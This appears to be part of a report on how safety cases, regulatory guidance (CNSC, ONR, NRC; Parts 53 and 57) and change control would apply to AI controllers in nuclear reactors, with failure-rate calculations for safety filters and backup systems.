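A safety case can rest on conventional backup systems instead of the AI's behaviour. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a paper from the Halden project in Norway, begins with a learned controller that regulates the level of a tank in a chemical plant. Before using one in a nuclear plant, Bye would ask the NRC's three standard questions about risk: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. If engineers confine the controller to a few inputs and outputs, they can test it for exactly its intended use, which he thinks answers the first two questions. The backup systems deal with the consequences.

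Testing is the weakest part of this argument. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), states that no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail. The regulators also consider it impossible to gain significant assurance about most AI systems from testing alone, because the systems have too many internal states.

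If the AI's failure probability is unknown, a cautious analysis assumes that the AI always proposes harmful commands, so every filter failure takes the plant outside the covered states. If the filter fails once in 100 years, this happens at ten times the target rate. Adding a self-check that catches nine in ten filter failures and immediately transfers control to a simple backup would reduce the rate to once in 1,000 years, which meets the target if the backup works. The calculation does not depend on how the AI behaves, so it still holds if the licensee replaces the AI with another model.

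The safety case has to show that the confinement is complete. Bye warns of hidden links between systems and unforeseen common causes of failure. The joint paper gives an example in which an AI with no control over the plant analyses maintenance data and recommends less maintenance on the turbine. The turbine then trips more often, which trips the reactor and places extra demands on the safety systems. Even if the safety case makes no claim about the AI, it has to count the trips that the AI could cause.

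This strategy also leaves a gap wherever the original safety case relied on an operator. In the AP1000 dilution case, for example, Westinghouse relies on a person to stop the dilution. If nobody is at the plant, a designer who makes no claim about the AI needs a remote operator or a conventional interlock, such as one that shuts off the pure water when the rods pass a certain depth.

### Claiming credit for verified behaviour

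Alternatively, the designer could claim that the controller itself will recognise the dilution and stop it, which could allow a plant to run with fewer people. The controller's ability to respond then becomes part of the safety case, and a failure to respond is a safety failure.

Taking credit for the controller's good behaviour can greatly reduce the estimated rate at which harmful commands get through the filter. Suppose the designer can show that the controller proposes a harmful command only once in ten years, at times unrelated to the filter's failures. If the plant tests the filter every month, a failure goes unnoticed for half a month on average. A filter that fails once in 100 years is then out of action for about 0.04 per cent of the time, and a harmful command gets through about once in 24,000 years.

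The result depends heavily on the filter and controller failing independently. If one filter failure in 20 has a cause that also makes the controller issue a harmful command, such as a fault in shared code, excursions occur about once in 1,850 years. That still meets the target, but the rate is 13 times higher than it would be if the failures were independent.

The designer also has to justify the figure of one harmful command in ten years. By the 3/n rule, this takes about 30 years of operation without a harmful command. Designers of the first reactor would have no such record, but a fleet of 30 identical reactors could collect that evidence in a year, provided the policy stayed the same and the reactors' experience was varied enough to be representative.

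If the controller has to perform a safety function, the standard is much higher. Bye notes that an AI engineer may be satisfied with correct answers 94 per cent of the time, while nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million. Demonstrating that rate by random testing would take about three million independent tests without a failure. A proof of the policy set could replace many of these tests, but for the dilution case it would have to include the stuck valve, the delayed effect of boron and instrument errors. Current tools can't produce such a proof for a network that runs a whole reactor.

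There is also little precedent. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria*, a review listed by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found that nuclear plants were using AI only in applications unrelated to safety. Bye thinks a fully autonomous plant might be acceptable where the worst accident would do little harm, such as underground in a remote area or on the Moon, but he expects regulators to keep requiring some human oversight of ordinary industrial plants.

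But a safety case that relies on human oversight needs evidence that the oversight will work. Bye asks whether people can still intervene after long periods of only monitoring, and whether a generation that has never operated a plant by hand will have the skill to do so. A designer who makes no claim about the AI but relies on a remote operator has to answer these questions. For slow events like the dilution, a simple interlock may be easier to justify than either the person or the AI.

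A designer could also combine the two strategies by claiming credit only for a part of the controller small enough to verify, such as a network that regulates the water level in a steam generator. The designer would make no claim about the larger system that plans the plant's power schedule, and would rely on a filter to check its requests.

### The three regulators' joint paper

The joint paper of September 2024 sets out principles and says that they are neither requirements nor guidance. Each regulator will make its own assessment, so approval in one country does not guarantee approval in another.

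The paper sorts AI systems by their autonomy and by how seriously their failure could affect safety or security. A reactor controller would fall into the group with high autonomy and serious consequences, where people may not have time to check each output. For this group, the regulators say that either the AI must work properly or more robust equipment must be able to mitigate its failure. These options correspond to the two strategies for the safety case.

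In their paper, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC generally favour relying on equipment other than the AI. They recommend the simplest technology that can do the job, and suggest using conventional systems to limit the AI's inputs and outputs. They reason that if every output within those limits is safe, engineers may be able to trust the overall system without trusting the AI. They add that for some uses the consequences of failure may be so severe that AI would be very hard to justify.

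Reachable-set analysis could help apply this advice because, as the two-rod benchmark showed, checking outputs one at a time isn't enough. Limits on the AI's output are safe only if every sequence of outputs within them keeps the plant inside its own limits, which is a condition on the any-command set. The regulators don't describe it in these terms.

The paper also allows for future claims about the AI itself. It says new design and analysis techniques may eventually verify AI for uses where failure has serious consequences, but developers would first have to demonstrate these techniques clearly.

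### The NRC's gap assessment

In October 2024, according to NRC, the agency issued a study of whether its existing rules and guidance suit AI. The Southwest Research Institute carried it out, starting with regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply with the regulations. It found possible gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories. Nuclear Engineering International explains them as follows:

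| Category | Possible gap |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | Guides assume that a person takes an action that AI could take |
| Special computations | Guides don't say enough about how to evaluate calculations that use AI |
| Testing before and during start-up | AI may need extra tests, including tests of malfunctions, fail-safe design and cybersecurity |
| Habitability under autonomous operation | Guides protect people in the control room, but an unstaffed plant may only need to protect equipment |
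| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | Guides assume that people carry out routine checks (the largest category) |
| Software for safety-related uses | Existing guides apply to AI but may need additions |
| Radiation safety support | Guides reserve some tasks for certified professionals |
| Training and human factors | It is unclear whether operators should train for tasks that AI performs, or whether AI needs a switch for handing over control |

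The regulations are more flexible than the guides. Most require an action without specifying that a person must perform it. They also rarely prescribe how to do a calculation, except for emergency core cooling and the fracture toughness of metal, where they call for physics-based models.

The category of special computations could affect reachable-set analysis. Conventional set propagation uses no AI, but Feng and colleagues' method uses neural networks to approximate the set of dangerous states. An applicant who used such a method would need to justify the calculation as well as the controller.

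The institute also recommended that AI systems detect inputs very different from their training data, detect abnormal outputs, and stop errors from spreading. The DARE method described earlier is one way to detect such inputs, and a safety filter can help stop errors from spreading. However, in that study the institute didn't ask for proof that the plant can't leave its limits.

In *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, Dennis (September 2025) reported that an NRC working group preferred to write new guidance, ranging from an internal desk guide for staff to a general regulatory guide on AI. Its least preferred options included making new regulations, changing nothing, revising the existing guides one at a time, and relying on industry AI standards. The group recommended starting with specific uses, such as online monitoring. Dennis said applicants and reviewers will find it hard to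 judge whether an application is complete until guidance exists, so he recommended meeting early and sharing drafts.

The NRC held another public workshop on 15 September 2026, covering progress on regulatory and technical questions about AI. Applicants still have no settled list of the evidence the agency would accept for an autonomous controller.

### Part 53 and Part 57

Part 53, the newer set of licensing rules for commercial reactors, became final in March 2026. Its proposed version included a way to screen for "self-reliant-mitigation" facilities, which can limit the effects of an accident without human help. As of July 2025, NRC staff planned to adapt this screening to review remote and autonomous operation at plants that apply under the older rules. They scheduled longer-term guidance for both sets of rules for summer 2027.

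NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) proposes a third set of rules, Part 57, for reactors whose accidents would have limited consequences. The NRC has in mind designs that produce from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts. It aims to issue some operating licences within 6 to 12 months of accepting an application. The agency published the proposal on 1 May 2026, and an executive order requires the final rule by 23 November 2026, but the rule was still a proposal as of early October.

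Under the proposal, companies could run reactors remotely or autonomously. The blog post *NRC Part 57*, by genathekernel, describes one licensed operator running a whole fleet from elsewhere, with nobody at the reactors. Some of the proposed rules for staff, such as those on fatigue and working hours, would also cover people who operate or direct work on safety-significant equipment from a remote facility.

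The proposal would also let a licensee design its own programme for drug and alcohol testing and for managing fatigue if the reactor needs no operator action to stay within a criterion in section 57.25(a), or if no credible operator or maintenance error could take it past that criterion. The provision concerns human error and sets no standard for software, but a designer could apply the same test to an autonomous controller by asking whether any command could take the reactor past the criterion. The any-command set would help answer that question.

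According to genathekernel, the safety case for a Part 57 reactor centres on a bounding accident analysis, in which the developer shows that even the worst credible release would give a radiation dose outside the site below the limit. The top claim then no longer has to be that the plant stays in certain states, provided the harm from even the worst state is acceptable.

The 22-megawatt Holos-Quad can serve as an illustration, whether or not it would qualify. If its drum formula applies to each drum separately, turning all eight from fully inward to fully outward adds about 4,090 pcm of reactivity. The analyst could assume that the controller does this as fast as the hardware allows and calculate the release. If the dose stays below the limit, the analyst needs no information about the policy for the safety case. The analyst must still start from the worst possible state, such as a core with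 little xenon, and could use an any-command calculation to check that the controller can't create a worse one.

The NRC has not settled its approach to autonomy. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* says the agency asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation, among other subjects. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* says the assumptions behind such operation are among the details that will determine whether the rule works as intended.

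### What regulators accept in place of a reachable set

None of the requirements and recommendations described above asks for a reachable set. Regulators instead look for several kinds of evidence that it could support:

- accident analyses that start from the worst permitted state
- conventional equipment that limits what the AI can do
- independent layers of protection
- tests of the software and the complete system
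- monitoring for unfamiliar inputs and declining performance
- evidence that people can take over when they need to

In a separate final rule, the NRC amended Parts 50 and 53 to let applicants use earlier US Department of Energy or Department of War authorisations of demonstration reactors to help show that a design performs its safety functions. For an autonomous plant, this evidence would be most useful if the demonstration reactor had the same controller and faced similar demands.

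A designer would therefore have to explain why a reachable set is relevant and persuade the regulator to trust the method. The limits on the AI's commands may be the easiest place to start, because regulators already recommend them and the calculation doesn't require a model of the neural network.

### Retraining and change control

A safety case describes one version of the plant, and retraining the controller changes the plant. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that retraining can introduce new biases or fit a network too closely to its training data. They also say that if an AI system changes in response to feedback, earlier confirmation of its performance can quickly become obsolete.

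For reactors licensed under the older US rules, section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out when a licensee may make a change without the NRC's prior approval. It applies to changes to the plant or procedures described in the safety analysis report. The licensee must first obtain a licence amendment if the change requires new technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria, which are combined into six rows here:

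| The change would | Question for a retrained controller |
|---|---|
| Increase the frequency of an analysed accident more than minimally | Will it withdraw rods or dilute boron by mistake more often? |
| Make important safety equipment more than minimally likelier to malfunction | Will it cause more wear on rods or valves? |
| Make the consequences of an analysed accident or malfunction more than minimally worse | Will it leave the plant in worse starting states? |
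| Make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result | Could it combine commands in a way that no analysis covers? |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier against radioactive release | Could it bring the fuel or coolant boundary past that limit? |
| Depart from the method used in the safety analysis | Does the new proof use a different method? |

If the original safety case doesn't rely on any claim about the AI, retraining may be easy to justify. The rate of excursions was calculated on the assumption that the controller always proposes harmful commands, so a new policy can't increase the calculated rate if the filter and command limits stay the same. But the licensee would still have to check the number of trips and the wear on equipment, unless the original analysis also used worst-case assumptions for these.

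If the safety case takes credit for the AI's behaviour, the licensee has to repeat the proof for the new network. Even a successful proof may not be enough to avoid a licence amendment. For example, the original tool might be unable to verify the new network, so the licensee switches to a tool that uses a different method and gives tighter bounds. Section 50.59 lets a licensee change parts of the existing method if the results are conservative or essentially the same. But switching to another method is a departure that requires an amendment, even if the new proof is correct, unless the NRC has approved that method for the intended use. The licensee could reduce this problem by having the NRC approve several tools at the start.

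Each update should also be compared with the version in the original analysis, because small increases compound. Ten updates that each raise the number of trips by 5 per cent raise it by 63 per cent in total.

A controller that learns continuously doesn't fit this process, because the licensee has to evaluate changes in writing before making them. The licensee could instead ask the NRC to approve a range of policies in advance. In the temperature example, the safety analysis report could describe the range of feedback strengths that the proof covers. If fixed software blocks any value outside that range, an update within it arguably leaves the plant as the report describes it. This approach would be much harder for a network with thousands of weights.

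The NRC may also change its licensing rules. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, reports a proposed 553-page revision. The proposed Part 57 has its own section on revising a plant's licensing information. In Britain, nuclear site licences require operators to classify changes by their importance to safety, so a retrained controller would normally need less scrutiny if it had no safety function.

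An update could also be a common cause of failure across a fleet of identical reactors. A licensee could install it on one reactor first, but the evidence would build up slowly. By the 3/n rule, a year without a harmful command at one reactor is consistent with a rate of up to three such commands a year. If the licensee then installed the update on 100 reactors, that rate would mean up to 300 a year across the fleet.
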